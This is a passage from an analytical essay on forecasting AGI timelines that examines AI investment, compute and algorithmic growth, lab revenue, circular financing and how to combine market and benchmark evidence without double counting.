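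Coordination had not gone nearly that far by the end of November. Within days of Amodei's call, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that acting on it would be harder than agreeing with it. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary and concern safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company may train its models. A month later, Google announced a new Gemini model hours before its quarterly results, partly to counter the impression that it had fallen behind.

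A real agreement to slow down would be evidence that the laboratories believed AGI was near, which would raise a forecast of AGI by a given date, but the delay itself would lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, and every leading laboratory then accepts a slowdown that delays it by a year. Suppose also that this agreement had a 10% chance of happening if AGI had been on course to arrive by then, and an 8% chance otherwise. News of the agreement would raise the forecast to about 29%. If that probability is spread evenly over the six years from 2027, the one-year delay would then lower it to about 24.5%, just below the original 25%.

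## Investment as a cause of progress

A pension fund that buys a data-centre bond for its yield may have no opinion about AGI, but its money pays for the same chips as money from investors who expect AGI by 2030. How much sooner this money brings AGI depends on how it turns into better models and how much progress would continue without it.

### From money to capability

Most of the money reaches the AI laboratories indirectly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes how cloud companies buy the chips, build the data centres and rent out the computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own no large data centres, and their biggest costs are computing power and skilled staff. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million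 in all of 2023.

Laboratories get more computing power partly by spending more and partly because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5x a year and that chip performance per dollar rises 1.49x. Multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to Epoch's estimate that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (uncertainty range 4x to 6x). If spending on each model had stayed flat, growth would have been about 1.5x a year.

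Some of the extra money has paid for longer training runs instead of more chips. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which making them longer stops being worthwhile. Laboratories will then need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

Researchers also use computing power to run experiments, from which they learn how to get the same performance with less of it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put the gain at about 3.5x a year. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

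Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether more computing power makes models more capable when the algorithms stay the same. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose steadily with training compute across a roughly 10,000-fold range, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Two families are not much evidence, but the result fits the wider trend.

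### How much a loss of funding would delay AGI

Suppose for illustration that AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If computing power grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year and AGI takes about 2.6 years. If investors stop increasing their spending, so that computing power grows 1.4x a year while algorithms still improve 3x, effective compute grows 4.2x a year and AGI takes about 4.8 years.

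This assumes that algorithms improve just as fast when researchers have less computing power for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite. In their model,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the computing power used for experiments, λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because ideas get harder to find, E has to keep growing to maintain the same rate of progress. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of E eventually halves the growth rate of A.

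In the example, a drop from 5x to 1.4x cuts the growth rate of computing power by about four-fifths, measured on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms slow down in proportion, they improve only 1.26x a year, and AGI takes more than 12 years. The table shows how long AGI would take under different assumptions:

| Yearly growth in computing power | Algorithms unaffected | Half of algorithmic progress depends on it | All of it depends on it |
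|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.5x | 3.4 years | 3.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.4x | 4.8 years | 6.9 years | 12.2 years |

Nobody has measured this dependence well. A reply to Vladimir Nesov's blog post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* claims that more than 90% of algorithmic progress follows from growth in computing power, while others in the same debate say about half. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) The effect may also take time. A commenter on Nesov's earlier post, *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), guesses that if all growth in computing power and hiring stopped, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half. If so, the column in which algorithms are unaffected is a fair guide to a short crash, but the other two matter more in a long one.

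Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

Results since then don't fit the model very well. The doubling time of METR's horizon has fallen from about seven months to about four. If growth in horizons is strictly proportional to growth in computing power, computing power would have had to go from growing 5x a year to about 17x. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew only about 4x in each of 2024 and 2025. Something else must have contributed, such as better training on tasks with checkable answers, or AI systems helping with research. The model leaves out AI systems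 that do research because it assumes that only computing power limits algorithmic progress. The long delays it predicts are probably too pessimistic if AI is already doing much of the research, although those systems also need chips to run on.

### Whether spending growth has to slow

Nesov explained in a 2025 post why the recent pace can't last. The largest system for training a single model cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and he expected one to cost $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate, the cost would reach about $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible. It would reach $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had already become far more capable. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as chips improve, which he put at 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth he projected for 2022–2028 would then take until about 2050.

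Benjamin Todd similarly expects growth in the supply of electricity, chip factories and researchers to slow between about 2028 and 2032. He argues that either AI becomes good enough to speed up its own development by around 2030, or progress slows and AGI becomes less likely in each later year. He gives the two outcomes roughly equal odds.

The chance of reaching AGI in a given year falls when effective compute grows more slowly. If a forecaster gives each further tenfold increase in effective compute a 10% chance of producing AGI, the yearly chance is about 12% when effective compute grows 15x a year and about 6% when it grows 4.2x. If algorithmic progress also slows in proportion to the growth of computing power, the yearly chance is about 2.5%.

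The philosopher Toby Ord also expects a slowdown, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he points out that part of the early growth came from switching existing chip capacity to AI, which companies can't do indefinitely. His median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science, is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He expects a slowdown to spread the probability over many decades, and he doesn't rule out AGI within the next year.

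SpaceX plans to spend about twice as much in 2027 as Nesov expected a training system to cost in 2028, though not all of it will go into one system. This hardly changes the argument, because costs that grow 2.35x a year soon reach any spending limit. Doubling the limit delays the slowdown by about ten months, and raising it tenfold delays it by less than three years.

Other objections concern how sharp the slowdown would be. A commenter on Nesov's post expects Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which could make data centres 30–60% cheaper. Nesov replies that this would happen only once and would save less than three of the 22 years. Laboratories can also use a larger share of existing chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had only 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power keeps growing 4x a year and the world's keeps growing 3x,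 they will use about 80% of the total within five years. Epoch calculates that continuing to grow 4x a year after that would require total investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop if spending levels off, because constant spending still adds chips. If the world's stock of AI computing power has just tripled in a year and spending stays flat, the stock still doubles the following year, assuming chips improve at Epoch's rate and nobody retires old ones. The year after, it grows about 1.7x. Annual growth would take several years to fall to 1.4x or 1.5x unless spending dropped.

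A forecaster can accept all this and still expect AGI soon. In his later post, Nesov gives a 50% chance that AI will begin to improve itself rapidly by 2032, before he expects the worst of the slowdown. The argument matters more for the probability he gives to later dates. Someone whose median is 2031 can leave it almost unchanged while moving much of their probability for the late 2030s to later decades.

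### What money can't buy quickly

Extra money buys less computing power when chips and electricity are scarce. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. A laboratory that doubled its budget over that period would get only about 1.5 times as much computing power.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2025 that the company might end up with chips it couldn't plug in, because it was short of power and finished buildings. A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses enough electricity for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The Business Times cites an estimate by Data Center Watch that local opposition blocked or delayed about $200 billion in projects in the first half of 2026.

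Memory is another constraint, because AI chips need fast memory packaged beside the processor and only three large manufacturers supply most of it. One commenter on Nesov's 2025 post calculated that AI used only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Those lines could have made more AI chips, but output could grow only as fast as the supply of memory and packaging. Nesov now thinks the machines that print the finest circuits will be the main limit from about 2028. A critic replies that chip makers can see the demand coming and will expand in time.

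Construction also takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Companies can buy tens of thousands of chips within about six months, but a new chip factory takes four to five years. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money therefore wait longer each time. By this estimate, a laboratory on course to own a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by 2030 would not own it until around 2035.

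So far, companies have moved faster than that. Epoch initially calculated that OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing 2.2x a year, and in November 2026 it put the growth at 3x. xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes one to two years.

Shortages also soften the effect of a crash. If some buyers drop out, prices fall, and those who remain get more computing power for their money. Most AI chips don't belong to the leading laboratories, which could rent the ones others no longer want. Anthropic did something like this in 2026, when it rented all of xAI's first Colossus data centre. A 20% fall in total spending might therefore reduce the leading laboratories' computing power by much less than 20%.

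### How far the build-out depends on lenders

Hyperscalers issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times. At that pace, they would raise $388 billion over the full year, a little over half of what the four largest companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. Not all of this money pays for data centres, but the companies depend on lenders far more than they did two years ago.

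However, the four companies' existing businesses still generate about $660 billion a year in cash, which roughly covers their capital spending. If that cash grows by another 24%, it will reach about $820 billion in 2027. The companies could then increase capital spending by roughly 13% without borrowing or selling shares, if they paid no dividends. Analysts expect an increase of about 40%. If lenders lost confidence, the build-out would grow considerably more slowly, but it wouldn't have to shrink.

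Other companies are more exposed. Oracle has borrowed heavily to supply OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion, and OpenAI loses billions of dollars a year. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases on a data-centre campus that will house Nvidia chips for OpenAI. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, its suppliers would lose a customer and part of their investment.

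Some investors are already preparing for this. Trading in credit default swaps on seven AI-linked companies rose from about $2 billion a week in July 2026 to more than $9 billion in September. The increase suggests that more investors want protection against default, though not that they consider it likely. The Business Times adds that companies took on debts with fixed interest and lease payments because they expected AI spending to keep accelerating, so they could run into trouble if it merely stopped accelerating.

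A long interruption would also reduce the computing power that companies already have. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the short life of AI equipment as a medium-term risk to the economy, and The Business Times reports that a chip may be profitable for only two to five years. Unlike the optical fibre of the telecoms boom, most of today's chips would be obsolete after a five-year slump.

### When AI research lost its funding

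Governments cut AI funding sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, both times after disappointing results. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI methods worked on small problems but failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The council cut its support, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI programmes. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, which applied rules written by specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain and failed on unforeseen cases. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its AI funding around the same time.

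Some funding was cut for reasons other than poor results. A 1969 American law, the Mansfield Amendment, stopped the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose. In 1976 DARPA declined to continue its speech recognition programme even though Harpy, a system built at Carnegie Mellon University, had met the programme's target of understanding about 1,000 words. DARPA had wanted a faster, less restricted system. IBM kept working on speech recognition, and its statistical methods later became standard.

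The funding cuts left the field with fewer students and experiments, but they probably delayed modern AI by less time than they lasted, because researchers also lacked fast enough computers, which extra funding couldn't have bought. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the current boom, took less than a week to train on two graphics cards designed for video games. By a rough calculation, the Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, would have needed about 90 years. Chips kept improving between 1976 and 2012 regardless of AI funding, because banks, offices and gamers paid for them.

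AI companies now pay for the most advanced chips and data centres themselves, so a crash today would affect computing hardware, the one input that kept improving through the earlier funding cuts. The history therefore supports the view that slow progress reduces investment, but it probably understates how much a loss of investment would slow progress now.

### A crash caused by a mistake

A fall in investment could delay AGI even if investors were wrong about the technology. Suppose they wrongly conclude that AI has stalled, and total spending on chips and data centres halves, to roughly its 2025 level. The world's computing power would then grow only about 1.5x a year. In the earlier example, if growth fell from 5x to 1.4x for two years and then recovered, AGI would arrive about 11 months late with algorithms improving as before, or about 19 months late if their improvement slowed in proportion.

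A crash in share prices should lengthen a forecaster's timeline even if she is sure the investors are wrong, because it could cut spending and delay AGI. If she gives AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2032, spread evenly over six years, a one-year delay lowers it to about 21%. If she thinks the crash has only a 50% chance of causing a spending cut that leads to this delay, she should lower her estimate to about 23%. After the sell-off of autumn 2026, the largest companies had barely changed their plans, so the chance of such a cut was probably well below 50%.

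## Revenue as a measure of capability

Investors are unlikely to keep paying for AI computing power unless customers eventually cover the cost, so AI laboratories' revenue affects how long the spending can last. Some forecasters also treat revenue as evidence of what the models can do. A company can train a model to do well on a test, but it is harder to persuade thousands of firms to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. Revenue also comes from work that customers want done now, whereas a share price depends on guesses about profits many years away.

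Anthropic's revenue follows use especially closely. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of this revenue comes from customers who pay based on how much they use the models, which the company calls "pay-for-intelligence". These customers can cut their spending as soon as the models stop being useful to them.

### How the AI Futures Project uses revenue

The simplest way to forecast from revenue is to extend the trend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) started with revenue of about $20 billion a year for the leading AI companies and growth of 4.1x a year, which reaches $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. It gave this method limited weight because earlier technology booms all levelled off and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

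In August 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, added revenue to its main model. The model forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder stage, at which it could replace an AI company's software engineers. Previously the forecast was based on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and METR had pointed out that one uncertain parameter could move the date by two decades. The group therefore added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One uses revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

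The revenue method assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch index. It then links the index to the annualised revenue of the leading model developer, which has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The forecasters guess what the leading company's revenue will be when it first has an automated coder, then use the model to calculate when effective compute will reach the level corresponding to that revenue.

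In the model, the index currently rises 15 points a year, so the formula implies revenue grows 10x a year. Anthropic has grown about that fast for several years, but the forecasters expect a slowdown and use 5–7x, or a tenfold rise in revenue for every 18 to 21 points. The method links revenue to capability rather than to time, so it can account for slower growth in computing power. For example, if the index rose only 7.5 points a year, annual revenue growth would drop from 6x to about 2.4x.

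The revenue of a company with an automated coder is hard to guess, but the total earnings of software developers are a rough guide, since an automated coder could do most of their work. American developers earn roughly a quarter of a trillion dollars a year, and developers elsewhere probably earn at least as much. But a company could automate all of this work and collect only a fraction of those wages if its rivals sold the same service cheaply.

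The table shows how much the guess matters. It uses invented thresholds and starts from Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion on 31 October 2026. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* cites the company's filings for that figure.

| Revenue with an automated coder | Date if revenue grows 6x a year | Date if revenue grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | July 2027 | January 2028 |
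| $1 trillion | March 2028 | February 2029 |
| $3 trillion | November 2028 | February 2030 |

Two forecasters whose revenue thresholds differ tenfold would predict dates only about 15 months apart if revenue grew 6x a year, and about two years apart if it grew 3x. The method is therefore much less sensitive to its most doubtful guess than the time-horizon method is. Its main weakness is that it assumes revenue will keep growing at a steady rate.

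### Combining revenue with uplift and time horizons

In his simple version of the uplift method, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

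Nobody has measured the current uplift well. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4x in spring 2026, but they may have been too optimistic. The estimate of growth relies partly on a rough comparison of that average with an earlier median of 1.25x, which came from a different group, some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool.

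Each forecaster combines the three methods using their own weights. They give uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of its value at full automation. It counts for 49.9% of Kokotajlo's forecast, according to a reader who quoted the model's website in a comment on the AI Futures Project's update. His median with the uplift method alone was October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. This is earlier than the simple calculation gives, partly because the gain doubles faster in the full model as automation advances. The same reader gives November 2028 as Kokotajlo's overall median for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down.

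Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods "independently" gave almost the same date for the automated coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the methods are less independent than that suggests, because they all rely on the same projection of effective compute and the same person chose the parameters for each. If computing power grows more slowly than the group expects, all three dates will be too early. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

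Brendan Halstead, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, trusts the combined result less. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. American rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, but figures for part of a year are usually unaudited. Run rates aren't part of the accounts, and each company calculates its own. OpenAI has filed only a confidential prospectus, so most of its recent figures come from leaks.

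Anthropic's figures up to June come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026), and its third-quarter figure comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The table's OpenAI figures come from Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*, Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026), Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

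| Company and period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Part-year accounts |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Part-year accounts |
| Anthropic, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion run rate | Stated by the company |
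| OpenAI, 2024 | $6 billion run rate | Stated by the company |
| OpenAI, 2025 | over $20 billion run rate | Stated by the company |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion run rate | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, end of September 2026 | about $50 billion run rate | Documents for investors, seen by the Financial Times |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | about $50 billion run rate | Unnamed sources |

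In December 2025, Anthropic expected its revenue run rate to reach around $26 billion in 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). By the end of October 2026, the run rate was about three times that. A forecaster who had believed the projection, relied only on revenue, and assumed growth of 6x a year would have to move her AGI date more than seven months earlier.

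Growth has since slowed. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion three months later, a pace of only about 2.4x a year. Growth was faster in October than in August or September, but the AI Futures Project's 5–7x may already be too high.

Run rates can also mislead people who compare companies. News reports in September put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion, $20 billion above the figure in its own documents. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors had applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI, starting from $40 billion in August and adding the 70% growth that OpenAI had reported. A person familiar with the matter instead told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with companies such as Nvidia. An error of this size would move a forecast based on the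 level of revenue by only about two months, but it would badly distort an estimate of recent growth.

### When revenue and capability move apart

A laboratory's revenue depends on how good its models are compared with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi attributes the slowdown mainly to relative quality, since users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. AI as a whole improved during those months, so a forecaster who looked only at Anthropic would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Adding up the revenue of all the leading laboratories reduces this problem.

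Revenue is an unreliable measure of capability when prices are falling. One reader of the August update points out that if enough laboratories offer similar models, competition could hold revenue down however capable the models become. OpenAI had already cut some prices in 2026 to compete with cheaper models. If prices halve and customers use twice as much, revenue stays the same while the models do twice as much work.

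OpenAI's revenue hardly changed between the end of September and the end of November, although it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If revenue had followed the AI Futures Project's rule of growing tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index had risen at its usual rate, the run rate would have grown from $50 billion to about $73 billion. A pricing error may explain a little of the shortfall. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that OpenAI mistakenly undercharged most users for the new models at launch. The models had also been on sale for only two weeks. But people familiar with the company mostly blamed a lacklustre reception, so customers may have noticed that the new models were less useful than their test scores suggested. If so, revenue provided information about the models that the benchmarks did not.

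Revenue can also grow without the models improving. OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising reached a run rate of $3 billion on one day in late November, up from $2 billion less than a month earlier. Revenue can grow, too, when more customers adopt a model that hasn't changed. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. Better models probably attracted many of them, but some would have come anyway as they heard about the product and their staff learned to use it.

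Computing power limits sales as well. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, and its annualized revenue rose from $6 billion to just over $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years, even though its models improved a great deal. Better models may have created the demand for the new capacity, but if this pattern holds, revenue mostly reflects how much computing power a company has to sell. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its formula leaves out the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers and the profit margin on it.

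### Circular financing

In circular financing, suppliers fund the customers who buy from them. Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, and in November 2026 Google and other suppliers together bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay Google up to $114.5 billion for computing power through 2033, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

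Suppose that Google pays $5 billion for new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the money on Google's computing power. Google then has its $5 billion back, still owns the shares and reports $5 billion in extra sales, even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

Anthropic's revenue hasn't changed. One reader of the August update trusts the revenue method least of the three because much AI revenue in 2026 came from trial projects and from computing contracts financed by suppliers. The objection about supplier financing applies to the sales of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the AI Futures Project uses only the revenue of the company that develops the models.

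Money from suppliers could still raise that revenue indirectly by letting a laboratory sell below cost. The effect seems small at Anthropic, whose operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue. It could be larger at OpenAI, which loses far more money.

An AI company's investors can also be its customers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft are for Anthropic. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a forecast assumes that revenue grows 6x a year, excluding that 25% would delay it by less than two months, even if all of it were circular. Circular sales would distort the forecast more if their share of revenue grew every year, because they would then inflate the growth rate too.

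### Whether customers produce more

Customers may pay for a great deal of AI work without producing much more. Even if AI writes a company's code much faster, someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find users for it. A laboratory that charges for each use earns money from all the extra code, including code that never reaches a user.

The same problem arises inside the laboratories. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. For example, if a researcher spends 60% of her time coding and that part becomes eight times as fast, she does the whole job only about 2.1 times as fast. Kwa estimates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, but he assumes that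 each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Epoch AI (2026) used language models to estimate how much engineering effort AI-assisted code would have taken without AI. The estimates rose from late 2025 to mid-2026. Epoch considers this suggestive evidence, but not proof, that AI caused the increase, since it had no comparison with engineers who worked without AI.

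Firms may buy AI before they know whether it raises their output, so repeat spending is better evidence than a first contract. The customers Anthropic had in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. Few firms would increase their spending that much on something they found useless, though many may have been expanding small trials whose results they hadn't yet measured.

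## Weighing the evidence together

AI shares fell in October 2026 partly because investors saw signs that Anthropic's revenue was growing more slowly, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). A forecaster who lengthens her AGI timeline because of the revenue figures, and again because of the fall in shares, may be counting the same news twice. Evidence about AGI often overlaps like this because investors, managers and forecasters react to many of the same models and company accounts.

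### Screening off and double counting

One piece of evidence screens off another when the second adds nothing for someone who already knows the first. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a given year, or odds of 2 to 3. A laboratory then releases a disappointing model. She thinks this is half as likely to happen if AGI will arrive by that year as if it won't, so her odds fall to 1 to 3, or 25%.

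The next day, the laboratory's shares fall. If they fell only because investors read the same test results, she has learned nothing new about AGI and should stay at 25%. If she halves her odds again, she counts those results twice and ends up at 1 to 6, or about 14%.

To combine two observations, A and B, correctly, she has to judge B in the light of A:

likelihood ratio of both = likelihood ratio of A × P(B, if A happened and the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(B, if A happened and the hypothesis is false)

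Here A is the disappointing model and B is the fall in shares. If shares fall after 80% of disappointing models whether AGI is near or far, B multiplies her odds by 80% divided by 80%, or 1. The order in which she hears the news doesn't affect her final forecast. If she had heard about the shares first, she would have suspected bad results and lowered her forecast then, and the results would have moved it less.

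Market and benchmark evidence often overlap only partly. For example, some traders might have heard that the laboratory's next training run is also going badly. Shares might then fall after 80% of disappointing models if AGI is far off, but after only 60% if it is near. The fall would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which lowers the probability that AGI is near from 25% to 20%.

A market can therefore add information when traders know about unpublished results or are better than the forecaster at judging deployment. She may have read every benchmark result without knowing how long a data centre waits for a grid connection, or whether banks are renewing their AI subscriptions. Korinek writes that people can most easily observe AI adoption in their own line of work, and that he often learns of new capabilities by looking over younger colleagues' shoulders. Share prices can combine many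 such observations from people in different industries.

Forecasts can also be double counted. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They describe these methods as independent and think the agreement strengthens the signal, though they add that all have significant limitations. But many survey respondents and bettors have presumably seen METR's time horizons and the same growth in computing power. If so, the agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

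### Three ways to use markets and benchmarks

Some forecasters would defer to markets, arguing that informed traders earn money by being right. This doesn't require most investors to have thought about AGI, and if everyone accepts a piece of news, the price can change with hardly any trading.

But informed traders may have too little money to correct the price. Anthropic alone was worth about $1 trillion near its low point on 25 November, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). Investors who expect AGI soon would need enormous sums to push up the price of every AI company if everyone else was willing to sell. Prediction market prices still implied some chance of Donald Trump keeping the presidency weeks after he lost the 2020 election, although anyone could profit by betting against him. Some of those markets capped the size of bets, however,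 so such an obvious error should be less likely in government bonds.

Other forecasters rely on capability measurements because traders have had no practice at pricing an event like AGI. Traders see thousands of quarterly results, and clients move their money to the people who predict them well. Nobody has yet made or lost money by being right or wrong about when AGI arrived, so clients can't have picked out the traders who are good at forecasting it. Share prices could therefore be a poor guide to the date of AGI even if they are excellent for forecasting next year's chip sales.

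The people who interpret benchmarks have had no such practice either. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's accuracy. They also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Benchmarks measure the technology itself, but a forecaster still has to judge how far a score is from AGI.

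One can also combine both kinds of evidence in an explicit model. Korinek's four groups of indicators are an early example. He calls research breakthroughs perhaps the most direct indicator, especially those that automate AI research, but finds it hard to judge what many small advances add up to. For new products, he recommends following benchmark results and also using the models oneself, which he thinks has no good substitute. His other two groups are financial markets and deployment across the economy. In financial markets, he expects investment, AI share prices and perhaps interest rates to rise as people come to expect AGI.

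Korinek's list is more a starting point for a model than a model, because he doesn't weight the indicators or discuss how they overlap. A system that automated much of AI research would soon affect all four groups of indicators, and a forecaster who updated on each group separately would count the same development four times. The AI Futures Project combines revenue, coding uplift and time horizons more explicitly, but its three methods share one projection of effective compute.

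The main advantage of an explicit model is that the forecaster has to write down how likely each observation was, given everything she has already counted. Other people can then dispute a particular number instead of her general outlook. The main danger is that small errors multiply. If ten observations are uninformative, but she gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 1, her estimate rises from 25% to 67%.

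### When a non-expert should defer to a price

Someone who can't evaluate AI research may find it attractive to defer to a market price, because doing so requires no technical judgement. Deferring makes most sense when the price depends directly on the event in question, informed traders will be paid soon if they are right, and similar events have happened many times.

The cost of insuring against a CoreWeave default meets these conditions fairly well. It reached a record on 5 November, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). An outsider who thought CoreWeave's debt was perfectly safe should probably have become less confident, since lenders study such risks for a living and have seen many companies default. The same goes for the chance that the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates at its next meeting.

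No widely traded asset pays out according to the date of AGI. Ten-year real bond yields come closest, and a non-expert can reasonably treat their level as some evidence against explosive growth within the decade. She has much less reason to defer to Nvidia's share price, which also depends on rivals, export rules and who runs the company. For AGI itself, she might do better to consult several forecasters who disagree and find out what each means by the term.

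### What each kind of evidence is good for

The table separates bonds from shares because AGI would affect them differently.

| Evidence | What it measures | If AGI is near | If AGI is far | Main distortion | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | Performance on a fixed set of tasks | Rapid gains spread to long, messy work | Gains stay mostly on checkable tasks | Contamination, cheating and a narrow choice of tasks | What can models do, and how fast are they improving? |
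| Long-term real interest rates | The price of having money now instead of later | Probably high, unless unequal gains hold them down | Close to past levels | Inflation and central bank policy | Do bond investors expect explosive growth within ten years? |
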